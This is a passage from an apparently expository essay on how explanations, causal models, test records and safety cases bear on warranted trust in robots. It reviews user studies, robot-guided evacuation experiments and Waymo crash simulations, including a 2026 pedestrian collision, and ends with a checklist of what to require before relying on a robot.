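| The decision | 30 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| The decision and a reason | 31 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| The decision, a reason and a counterfactual | 31 | 0.03 | 0.91 |

Love and colleagues report that people who got a reason predicted the robot's behavior significantly better than the control group. People who got both a reason and a counterfactual did no better than the control group and significantly worse than those who got only a reason.

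These differences come from very few answers. The means and standard deviations imply roughly 16 right and 9 wrong answers in the group given a reason, 14 right and 12 wrong in the control group, and 13 right and 12 wrong in the group given a counterfactual. If three of the right answers in the reason group had been wrong, it would have scored the same as the counterfactual group.

The two differences that the paper reports as statistically significant, 0.17 and 0.20, seem too small to be so. With about 30 people in each group and scores this spread out, two groups that had learned the same amount would differ by 0.2 or more almost four times in ten. The regression may have included something that its description leaves out, but neither difference would be significant in a plain comparison of the means.

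The experiment also had low statistical power, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Love and colleagues estimated a 77 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed in the main analysis, and a 69 per cent chance in the comparison between the two groups that got reasons. The chance was much lower for effects as small as the gaps between the means. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 would require about 320 people per group.

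Each person answered only one question, so a lucky guess counts as much as understanding. The question was always about the variable in the explanation. Someone who read about gaze, for example, never had to say what would happen if Bob moved further away. The researchers kept the test short and left out questionnaires because people were interrupting their day to take it. The results therefore don't show whether anyone trusted the robot more.

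The type of variable may also have mattered. Questions about distance had a mean score of 0.37, while those about gaze, engagement and detection confidence all averaged slightly below zero, but the advantage for distance was not statistically significant. Distance may have been easier because people can see how far away someone is, whereas few know how a robot measures engagement. That would not explain the low scores for gaze, which is also easy to see. People also tended to do worse when the photograph showed more than one person, although this too could be chance.

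Love and colleagues suggest that the counterfactuals may not have helped because the extra sentence gave people too much to take in, or because it encouraged a false idea of what the robot wanted. If the robot says it would have picked Person C had she been more engaged, a reader may conclude that it really wanted to talk to C and settled for A. The researchers did not measure confusion or mental effort, so they could not test either guess.

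The form of the test may have added to the difficulty. The counterfactual describes an imaginary change to the people in the photograph, and the question then adds Bob and an imaginary change to him. People in the third group had to keep the two imaginary scenes apart.

Even if the result holds up, it doesn't count against using counterfactuals to find explanations, because the same counterfactual search produced the reasons for both groups. The groups differed only in whether the robot also stated the counterfactual. Love and colleagues mention a similar result from an earlier study by van der Waa and others, in which explanations that gave a contrasting rule did not significantly improve people's predictions of an advice-giving system.

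### Ratings of explanations and robots

Other studies of causal explanations have relied on ratings. Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA, their program for explaining a self-driving car's manoeuvres. First, 54 people watched animations of four driving scenes and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. Another 200 people then rated a mixture of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones, without being in a car or controlling one. These raters scored CEMA's explanations at least as highly as the human ones.

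Half of the 200 participants answered questions about their trust in self-driving cars before reading any explanations, and half answered afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher among those who answered afterwards, with a standard error of 0.05, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.2 points. Everyone read a mixture of CEMA's explanations and others, so the increase can't be credited to CEMA's alone. People who rated CEMA's explanations highly also reported more trust, but people who already like self-driving cars may rate both more highly.

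In all four scenes, the experts' explanations present the car's manoeuvre as sensible. The study therefore couldn't test whether an explanation could make participants trust the car less when it was making a mistake.

Araujo and colleagues had 20 adults watch 16 short videos of Kaspar explaining why it could not see an animal. All were staff or doctoral students at the two universities involved. They rated each explanation on eight statements, including whether it was understandable, complete and useful. Average ratings were above the neutral point for every statement and every video.

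The survey had no comparison group, so people might have given similar ratings to explanations written without a causal model. One of the statements was "This explanation lets me judge when I should trust and not trust Kaspar." Agreeing with it doesn't show that people could make that judgment, and nobody had to decide whether to believe Kaspar. The researchers present the survey as a first step before studies with autistic children, who may respond quite differently from university staff.

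### Trust and satisfaction on a walk with a robot

In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on people who physically depended on a robot. A four-legged robot led them along a hallway by a rigid handle while a language model described obstacles and movements in up to eight words. Two of the 12 participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other 10 wore eye masks. Each person made six trips and filled in questionnaires about trust and satisfaction after each one.

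The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.949, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The researchers conclude that better explanations are critical for increasing trust, but the correlation doesn't establish this. A smooth trip could raise both ratings, and a bump could lower both. Some people give high marks to everything. People who trust the robot might also find its explanations more satisfying because of that trust. The questionnaires also overlap, because the one about trust includes questions about how well the robot communicates.

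The researchers also varied the explanations, which gives better evidence about causes.

| Content of the explanations | How often | Mean trust (1–5) | Mean satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles only | Every 3 seconds | Not stated in the text | 3.30 |
| Obstacles and planned path | Every 3 seconds | 3.81 | 3.74 |
| Obstacles and planned path, using more camera images | Every 2 seconds | 3.49 | 3.26 |

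People were significantly more satisfied with the second version than with the third. The difference in trust between these two versions was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Every version included some explanation, so the experiment can't show how much people would have trusted a robot that gave no explanations. The results suggest that frequent explanations can become a nuisance, though the two blind or visually impaired participants did not report being overloaded.

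In its explanations, the robot sometimes announced a turn that wasn't there, and one participant complained that its words and movements did not match. Some people also had minor collisions with walls or support beams that the robot's object detector had missed. Yet the two participants who were blind or visually impaired both said that the robot's definite way of speaking made them trust it, and one was reassured that "it wasn't guessing". A language model can sound just as definite when it is wrong, so their trust may have depended partly on how the robot spoke, regardless of what it told them.

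### Making the robot's movements look more competent

As with the cube-stacking robot, a causal model can help a robot change its behaviour as well as explain it. Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions*, used 2,964 eight-second recordings of people following a robot through a virtual warehouse. The followers rated how competent the robot seemed. The causal model uses the robot's turns and its progress towards the goal to predict whether a follower would consider it competent. If it predicts that they would not, a program searches for the nearest pattern of movement whose predicted chance of a high rating is over 90 per cent.

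To test the new movements, the researchers showed 80 people overhead videos of the warehouse. Each person saw ten scenes with the original movements and the same ten with the altered ones. They rated, from 1 to 5, how competent they thought the follower would find the robot.

| | Original movements | Altered movements |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes where the model was right to predict a low rating | 1.96 | 3.59 |
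| Scenes where the model was wrong to predict a low rating | 2.69 | 3.42 |

Diehl and colleagues describe the first improvement as 83 per cent. Percentages can mislead when a scale starts at 1. If this scale ran from 0 to 4, the same improvement would be 170 per cent. It is clearer to say that ratings rose by 1.63 points out of a possible 4, which is a large change.

Ratings also improved in the scenes where the model had misjudged the original movements. This is useful in practice, but it suggests that the altered movements may be better in general, whatever was wrong with the originals. The model tends to favour moving straight towards the goal, and the study had no comparison with a robot that always did so. Such a robot might have scored just as well.

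The raters watched the robot but did not follow it. In the altered videos, the follower and passers-by kept their original movements because the researchers could not predict how they would have reacted. In one of the 20 scenes, the altered movement sent the robot towards a wall because the causal model has no variable for walls. A program that searches for movements that look competent can therefore choose an incompetent one. Nobody in the study saw an explanation, so the improvement does not show whether explanations increase trust.

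### Following a robot that is wrong

The best-known evidence that people rely too much on robots comes from a staged fire, which Paul Robinette and colleagues described in the 2016 paper *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. According to Georgia Tech's announcement of the results, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, 42 volunteers who didn't know what the study was about followed an "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, to a conference room. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

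Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. The robot pointed towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway the volunteers had used to come in. In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed its directions, although half of them had seen it perform badly minutes before. The researchers tested different kinds of failure with the other volunteers. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

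Robinette and colleagues suspected that people under time pressure had come to see the robot as an authority figure. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers' conclusion that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning".

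The back exit was real, so following the robot there was not necessarily a mistake. The dark room case is clearer evidence of over-reliance. The experiment did not test explanations, but it shows that people may not become cautious even when they have just seen a robot perform poorly.

A later experiment with physical robots found that people still follow them readily. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning during a study with 112 people. A robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and about 95 per cent followed. This exit, like the back exit in the earlier experiment, was a real way out, so the high rate of following is not by itself evidence of over-reliance.

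People don't follow robots this readily in every study. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner cites a simulated evacuation in which a robot influenced only about 12 per cent of people to follow it. He argues that researchers can't assume laboratory results will hold in a real emergency, when people are often tense and inattentive and may react to a robot without considering how well it performs.

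In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), people in a simulated emergency had to choose between following a robot's directions and following an animated crowd. They were more likely to follow the robot when it gave explanations. Following the robot could save lives if it has detected a fire that the crowd hasn't noticed, but it could lead people into danger if the robot is mistaken. To tell whether the explanations helped, researchers would need to compare their effect when the robot is right and when it is mistaken.

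### Explanations that make people more careful

Over-reliance is also a concern for AI systems that only give advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites Lee and Chew (2023), among others, as warning that deferring too much to such advice can cause severe harm, particularly in clinical decisions.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports one way to reduce over-reliance. The researchers gave people counter-explanations, which present reasons against the AI's advice, only when their trust in the AI was high. In those situations, over-reliance fell by 10 to 23 per cent, and final decisions became 8 to 20 per cent more accurate. Counter-explanations helped less when people saw them every time. In one task, high-trust users who always saw them did worse than those who never saw them, perhaps because people stop reading a warning that always appears.

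A robot could use a similar method. For example, when a porter has accepted several reports in a row without checking, the robot could mention that sunlight can cause scanner errors. It would need a way to estimate the porter's trust. The study's participants also were not dealing with a moving machine, and a person in a robot's path may not have time to consider advice, as someone reading it on a screen usually does.

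Counterfactual explanations don't automatically make people careful. In *Show Me How* (2025), non-experts used a chatbot that expanded on counterfactual explanations. Novices knew little about the faults of language models and seemed inclined to rely too much on the answers, though the researchers did not measure over-reliance directly. Better-informed users were more cautious. The researchers recommend telling non-experts about known problems, such as invented information, before they use the system.

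### A study in which the robot is sometimes wrong

A study of the delivery robot could measure all of this with the porters' task described above. Participants would decide whether to accept each report of a blocked doorway or walk over and check. Checking would take them half a minute, and they would lose three minutes if they needlessly sent the robot the long way round, so they would have a reason to decide correctly. Before the study, engineers would have to confirm that the explanations accurately describe the robot's decisions by replaying those decisions and staging the counterfactual situations.

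The study would begin with a learning phase. Each participant would watch the robot stop at 12 doorways and find out each time whether the way was really blocked. At four of the doorways the way would be clear, and low sunlight on the scanner would have caused a false reading. After each stop, participants would read one of four texts, depending on their group. The table gives the texts for a false reading.

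| Group | Text after a false report |
|---|---|
| Decision only | "I reported that the doorway was blocked." |
| Empty explanation | "I reported that the doorway was blocked because that is what I found." |
| Cause | "I reported that the doorway was blocked because sunlight on my scanner made it read 40 centimetres." |
| Cause and counterfactual | The same, followed by "Without the sunlight, it would have read 300 and I would have driven on." |

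The empty explanation sounds like a reason but adds no information. If it raises trust as much as the true cause does, people trust the robot more because they were given an explanation, not because they learned anything from it. The last two groups would repeat the comparison from the university hall.

In the test phase, the robot would make 40 new reports without explanations, 12 of them false. Participants would see the light in the corridor and the state of the scanner, but not the doorway. Sunlight would cause six of the false reports. The other six would come from a visible smear of dirt on the scanner, which none of the earlier explanations had mentioned. Some of the sunlit doorways would really be blocked, so sunlight would be a reason to check a report but not proof that it was false.

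The main result would be the difference between the share of correct reports that people accept and the share of false ones. In the invented figures for the porters, this is 25 percentage points without an explanation, 0 with explanation A and 70 with explanation B. The researchers should also calculate it separately for sunlight and dirt, because an explanation that teaches people about sunlight could make them careless about dirt. They would then check more of the sunlit doorways than the control group does, but accept more of the false reports caused by dirt.

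After the test phase, participants would predict what the robot would do in several new cases, including some where its action depends on variables left out of the explanations. They would rate their trust and satisfaction last, so that the questions could not prompt them to think about trust while they were deciding whether to check.

Forty decisions per person give a much steadier measure than one question, but the study still needs many people because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. A small pilot would show how much people vary and therefore how many participants the researchers need. They should set that number and choose the main comparison before they collect the study's data.

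The participants should include hospital staff who would work with the robot, and at least part of the study should use a physical robot in a real corridor. Testing the same people again a few weeks later, without repeating the explanations, would show whether they still remember when to check.

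## Judging how much reliance a causal account justifies

A hospital that wants a robot to carry blood samples can ask the maker for test results, for a causal account of what makes the robot stop and go, or for both. Test results are easier to get and read. Whether the hospital also needs the causal account depends largely on how its corridors differ from the place where the maker tested the robot.

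### When conditions change

Suppose two robots work in a warehouse where everyone has to wear a fluorescent yellow safety vest. One robot stops when it detects a person, while the other stops when it detects fluorescent yellow. Each has met a person in its path 1,000 times and stopped every time. A robot that failed to stop 3 times in 1,000 on average would have only about a one in 20 chance of such a record, so both records are good evidence of a low failure rate in this warehouse, even though the robots stop for different reasons.

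| | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| A person in a vest | Stops | Stops |
| The same person, do(vest = off) | Stops | Drives on |
| A vest on a hook, nobody there | Drives on | Stops |

The two records are identical, and another thousand encounters of the same kind would not help anyone tell the robots apart. A correct causal model would, because it would have an arrow to the second robot's decision from the vest but none from the person. The second robot has the same fault as the network that learned to brake for a dashboard light.

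Observed correlations are a good guide until someone changes one of the correlated variables. Trust in people has a similar limit. Devitt (2018) points out in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* that a soldier who completes basic training has earned trust for certain activities with certain people, and that extending this trust to other work requires an argument. For a robot, an engineer can base that argument on a causal model, which lists what affects the robot's decisions, by checking whether a new building differs in any of those respects.

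*Building Trustworthy Human-Centric Autonomous Systems Via Explanations* (Gyevnar, 2024) gives an example in which a passenger asks a self-driving car why it changed lanes, and then what would have happened if it had missed a vehicle. The car replies that it would have stayed in its lane if it had been uncertain about its surroundings. The second answer is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the car, because it concerns a situation they have not seen. It still leaves out the worst case, in which the car misses a vehicle and computes no uncertainty. Gyevnar's stated aim is for people to know when not to trust a system, but he says his work on CEMA has yet to deal with this properly.

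### Recourse and warranted trust

In The Conversation's *How to make robots that we can trust*, Michael Winikoff argues that people need more than good performance before they will trust a system. They need explanations, especially when a correct decision looks wrong. For example, software that assigns tasks to rescuers after a disaster might give one of them a job that seems odd to her but suits the operation as a whole. People also need recourse, meaning a way to get compensation if the system harms someone, which lets them accept an imperfect system. Winikoff calls these requirements educated guesses because nobody had run the experiments to test them.

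Recourse often depends on a causal account. If the delivery robot breaks a visitor's ankle, the fault may lie with the scanner's maker, with the engineer who lowered the stopping limit, or with the hospital for hanging a mirror in the corridor. A court would want to know which of these caused the injury. Winikoff worries that an individual who sues a multinational is badly outmatched. The individual is even worse off if the company holds the only log. Winikoff mentions New Zealand's accident compensation scheme as a possible model. It pays injured people regardless of who was at fault, so a claimant needs much less of a causal account, although the hospital still needs one to prevent another accident.

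*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Alon Jacovi and colleagues, 2020) treats trust in an AI system as trust that it will keep to a particular contract, and counts that trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. If a nurse trusts the delivery robot because of its friendly voice, her trust is unwarranted even if the robot is excellent, because it would stay the same if the robot's scanner began to fail. But a nurse who has read a long and honest test record may also have warranted trust, so the definition doesn't settle whether she needs a causal explanation.

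### The case for relying on test results alone

Writing about medical AI in 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors have long relied on treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. Plausible medical theories have often been wrong. A rule that favoured explainable systems over more accurate ones could therefore harm patients.

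Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued more generally in 2018 that, even when a computer simulation is too complex for anyone to follow, we can be justified in believing its results if a reliable process produced them. Testing, robustness checks, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgment can all show that a process is reliable.

We also rely on people and animals without knowing the mechanisms behind their behaviour. A nurse can rely on a porter without knowing how his brain recognises a trolley. Devitt describes a rescue dog that digs someone out of an avalanche despite never having encountered an avalanche before, and counts this adaptability as a higher-order kind of reliability. A handler could test for this adaptability by trying the dog in many unfamiliar places, without a theory of how dogs find people.

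An explanation of one action also covers little beyond that action. Suppose the delivery robot stops for a porter and truthfully explains that it stopped because its scanner read 40 centimetres. Ten minutes later it drives into a glass door that the scanner can't detect. The explanation gave no reason to expect the collision.

These are good arguments against demanding an explanation for everything, but less clearly against causal knowledge, because modern drug trials are interventions. Researchers decide at random who gets the drug, so they learn that it makes a difference even if they don't learn how. If the warehouse had assigned vests at random, the second robot would have failed on the first morning, and no one would have had to look inside it.

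It is hard to know which conditions to vary in testing. Twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as vests, wet floors and low sun, produce more than a million combinations. Random testing covers each condition well but reaches few of the combinations, whereas an engineer who knows how the robot decides can rule most of them out. Test results can also become outdated. A drug such as aspirin is the same compound every year, but a maker can replace a robot's software overnight, and the old results then no longer describe the robot in use.

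### Proofs and safety cases

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a program has a stated property in every case a model allows. Winikoff's example is a guarantee that a car will never accelerate when it knows another car is directly ahead. For the delivery robot, a program could check every combination of inputs to the behaviour tree and confirm that Drive never runs when the reading is below 50 centimetres. This answers the objection that explaining one action does not guarantee how the robot will behave next.

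The guarantee is about what the car knows or the scanner reads. To prove that the robot never hits anything, the engineer also has to make assumptions about the scanner, the brakes and the floor. If the robot moves at speed v, takes time t to react and slows at a steady rate a, it needs a distance of

v × t + v² / (2a)

to stop. At 1 metre a second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, that is 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 metres, comfortably inside the 50-centimetre limit. A wet floor that halves the braking raises it to 0.6 metres, and the robot hits the trolley. The proof contains no mistake, but one of its assumptions has stopped being true. An environment model with an arrow from the floor to the braking would have warned her.

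A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. Kusano and colleagues (2023), who work for the driverless taxi company Waymo, write in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* that its goal is to demonstrate "an absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo's safety case also considers whether the cars behave as good citizens of the road. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes absence of unreasonable risk, which applies to particular events and hazards, from a positive risk balance, which applies to a system's overall performance. A car could do far less harm in total than human drivers and still take an unreasonable risk in one kind of situation.

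Causal models help with a common weak point in safety cases, the argument that a backup makes failure unlikely. Suppose a robot has two scanners, each of which misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both scanners miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if half of each scanner's misses happen when low sun blinds both, both miss at least one obstacle in 2,000, which is 500 times as many. Testing each scanner separately would give the same figures in both cases, so the engineer needs to know what causes the misses or to test the scanners together in low sun.

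### Whose goals the design serves

A robot can follow its design perfectly and explain itself truthfully while the design works against the person using it. In *Who Am I Dealing With?*, Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered (2025) argue that explaining only the robot can mislead people in such cases, because it draws their attention away from the designer.

In one example, an operator has to help a robot reach a flag, and the designer wants the operator to see advertisements on the way. The designer makes the robot wide, points it to the left and narrows a passage with boxes, so that its best remaining route runs past the ads. "The robot is wide and can only move through wide spaces" is a true explanation of the robot's choice, but it doesn't mention the ads.

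Their method works on task plans and looks for three things:

1. Facts about the robot that make its route the best one for reaching its goal.
2. Facts that show that every best route in this set-up also achieves the designer's goal.
3. A change to something the designer controlled that would make a best route without the ads possible.

The third is a counterfactual about the design. Without the boxes, for example, the robot could have taken a route with no ads. A program searches for the smallest set of facts and changes that does all this. The search averaged between 8 and 76 seconds on standard planning problems, compared with less than half a second for an explanation of the robot alone. Someone has to supply a guess at the designer's goal before the search can start. Designers may prefer to keep their goals hidden, so Caglar and colleagues expect the program to belong to users or outsiders.

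The researchers tested the explanations on 120 people in three equal groups. In each of six situations, a robot recommended a route with ads, and the participant could accept it or choose another. Watching an ad took about four seconds. Participants got a fixed payment, so the researchers assumed they would want to finish quickly.

| | Explanation of the robot only | Explanation of the robot and the designer |
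|---|---|---|
| Mean trust in the robot | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Mean trust in the designer | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Chose the ad-free route, out of two | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Chose the ad-free route, out of three | 35.0% | 9.2% |
| Chose the route the robot could not get through, out of three | 24.2% | 30.9% |

People who learned what the designer wanted trusted the designer more and were much less likely to choose the route that saved them time. The difference in trust in the robot between these two groups was only marginally significant. Their comments suggest they understood the explanation and then tried to help. One thought avoiding the ads might mean "failing the brief".

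Caglar and colleagues think the delay of a few seconds per ad was too short to matter to people, and they suggest paying participants for speed in future studies. Their explanation seems right, and it makes the result hard to apply to cases where the designer's goal costs the user money or puts her at risk. Some of the extra trust may also have been reasonable, since one of the questions asked how well people could predict the designer's choices. Still, the study gives a reason not to assume that disclosure alone protects people. For example, a hospital that learns its robot takes a longer route to pass the gift shop also needs to be able to change the route.

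Devitt describes a model from management research that divides trust into competence and integrity, and she suggests that what matters may be the integrity of the engineers and companies behind a system. A causal account of a robot's actions is mostly evidence about competence.

### Replaying fatal crashes

Companies also use counterfactuals to persuade the public to rely on their machines. In 2021 Waymo released a study intended, according to Axios' *Waymo study* (2021), to prove that its robot drivers are safer than humans. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) started from the 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and found 72 usable. An outside engineering firm reconstructed each crash from police reports, photographs and similar evidence, without knowing the work was for Waymo. Waymo then replaced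 one human driver at a time with its own software and simulated what would have happened.

| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who made the first unexpected move | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the car from behind. Some choices made the test harder for the software. Waymo reported the worst of five runs for each case, and the other simulated road user never tried to avoid the crash.

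The first row mostly shows that the software stops at red lights and stays in its lane, which follows from its design. The larger problem is that the study included only crashes that a human driver had failed to avoid. The humans therefore score zero by construction, and a different human might have avoided many of these crashes too. The study also used a single reconstruction of each crash without modeling the uncertainty in it, and it could not reveal crashes that only the software would cause. Scanlon and colleagues themselves warn against reading the results as a comprehensive estimate of safety.

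The 2022 paper by Scanlon and colleagues gives a fairer comparison. It uses NIEON, a model of a sober driver whose eyes are already on the danger. In the 16 simulated cases where the driver had to brake or swerve hard to avoid a crash, Waymo's software prevented 12 crashes and the modelled human prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the modelled human. Most of the software's advantage over the drivers who really crashed therefore came from those drivers' inattention, drinking and other lapses.

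The comparison with NIEON tests only reactions, a limit its developers state openly. The modelled human behaves as the software did, including driving at the same speed, until the moment of danger, so the comparison can't show whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly.

### What a human driver would have done

That limit mattered on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car with nobody in it hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and a "peer-reviewed model" estimated that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

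Waymo did not name the model, but it was probably NIEON or something close to it, because Waymo (2026) introduced a replacement, ReD (Reference Driver), only in June. If so, the imagined human's speed was set to 17 mph because that was the car's speed.

In *Recent accident just shows that Waymo vehicles drive too aggressively*, a letter to the Los Angeles Times, retired accident reconstructionist Debes (2026) objects that the comparison "misses the point". Debes argues that nobody should have been driving at 17 mph there, and calculates that 16 mph would probably have been slow enough to avoid her.

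A rough calculation supports both sides. Under steady braking, the distance a car needs is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance. Stopping from 15 mph takes only 15² = 225 units, so the car would have stopped in time. Stopping from 16 mph takes 256 units, which is too close to 253 for a rough calculation to settle. Waymo's hypothetical human driver, hitting the girl at 14 mph, would have braked over only 17² − 14² = 93 units. If people brake as hard as the car did, this driver started braking later, and we can keep that delay the same while lowering the starting speed.

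| Speed when the girl appeared | The car's speed at contact | The human's speed at contact |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | About 11 mph |
| 11 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

This ignores the girl's own movement. It suggests that Waymo and Debes were both right: the car reacts faster than a person, as Waymo said, but speed mattered too, as Debes said. A human who had slowed to 11 mph would have done better than the car did at 17 mph, despite slower reactions.

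A careful human driver would have had several reasons to slow down before the crash, and a model that takes the car's speed as given can't account for any of them. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, places the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign and crossed in front of it. Jalopnik's *Waymo Hits Child Near Elementary School* adds, citing USA Today, that a crossing guard and several other children were nearby.

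The NTSB's account, dated 3 March, gives no probable cause and no estimate of what a human would have done, so it does not confirm the 14 mph figure. Peer review does not confirm it either, since reviewers of a model do not check each later use of it. ReD has more outside involvement than most such models, but *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind it, has four authors at Waymo and three at Delft University of Technology.

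Waymo's overall record has better independent evidence behind it. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports the company's own claim, which uses a different measure.

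A good average safety record can hide a specific fault. Jalopnik also reports that a school district in Austin, Texas, counted 20 incidents in one year in which driverless taxis passed school buses that had their stop signs out and lights flashing. The incidents continued after Waymo issued a software update meant to prevent them. The insurers' figures are a good reason to ride in one of these cars, but they give little assurance that it will stop for a school bus. For that, a parent would want to know what the cars had been responding to when they passed the buses, and to see the repair tested.

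### What to ask for before relying on a robot

How many of these items to require depends on how serious a failure would be. A hospital might accept the first three for a robot that carries linen but require all of them for one that carries blood samples.

1. A written statement of the task, the places and the conditions the robot is for, checked with the people who will use it.
2. The full test record for the current software, with the number of trials, the failures, and who ran the tests.
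3. A list of conditions that always occurred together in testing, as people and vests did, and results from trials that separated them.
4. A causal account of the decisions that could hurt someone, with separate variables for what is there and what the sensors read. Someone other than its author should have replayed logged decisions and staged some of the counterfactuals.
5. The assumptions behind every proof or guarantee, and what the robot does when one of them fails.
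6. For each backup, the events that could disable it together with whatever it backs up.
7. What the designer or owner gains from the robot's behaviour, and which settings the user can change if that conflicts with her own needs.
8. For any claim about what a human would have done: who built the model, which human it represents, what it holds fixed (speed above all), how uncertain the answer is, and whether an outsider has repeated the calculation.
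9. A log that is complete enough to rerun a decision, a named person who must hand it over after an accident, and a way for an injured person to get compensation.
10. A promise to repeat the relevant tests after every change to the software or the building, and a date for the next review even if nothing seems to have changed.
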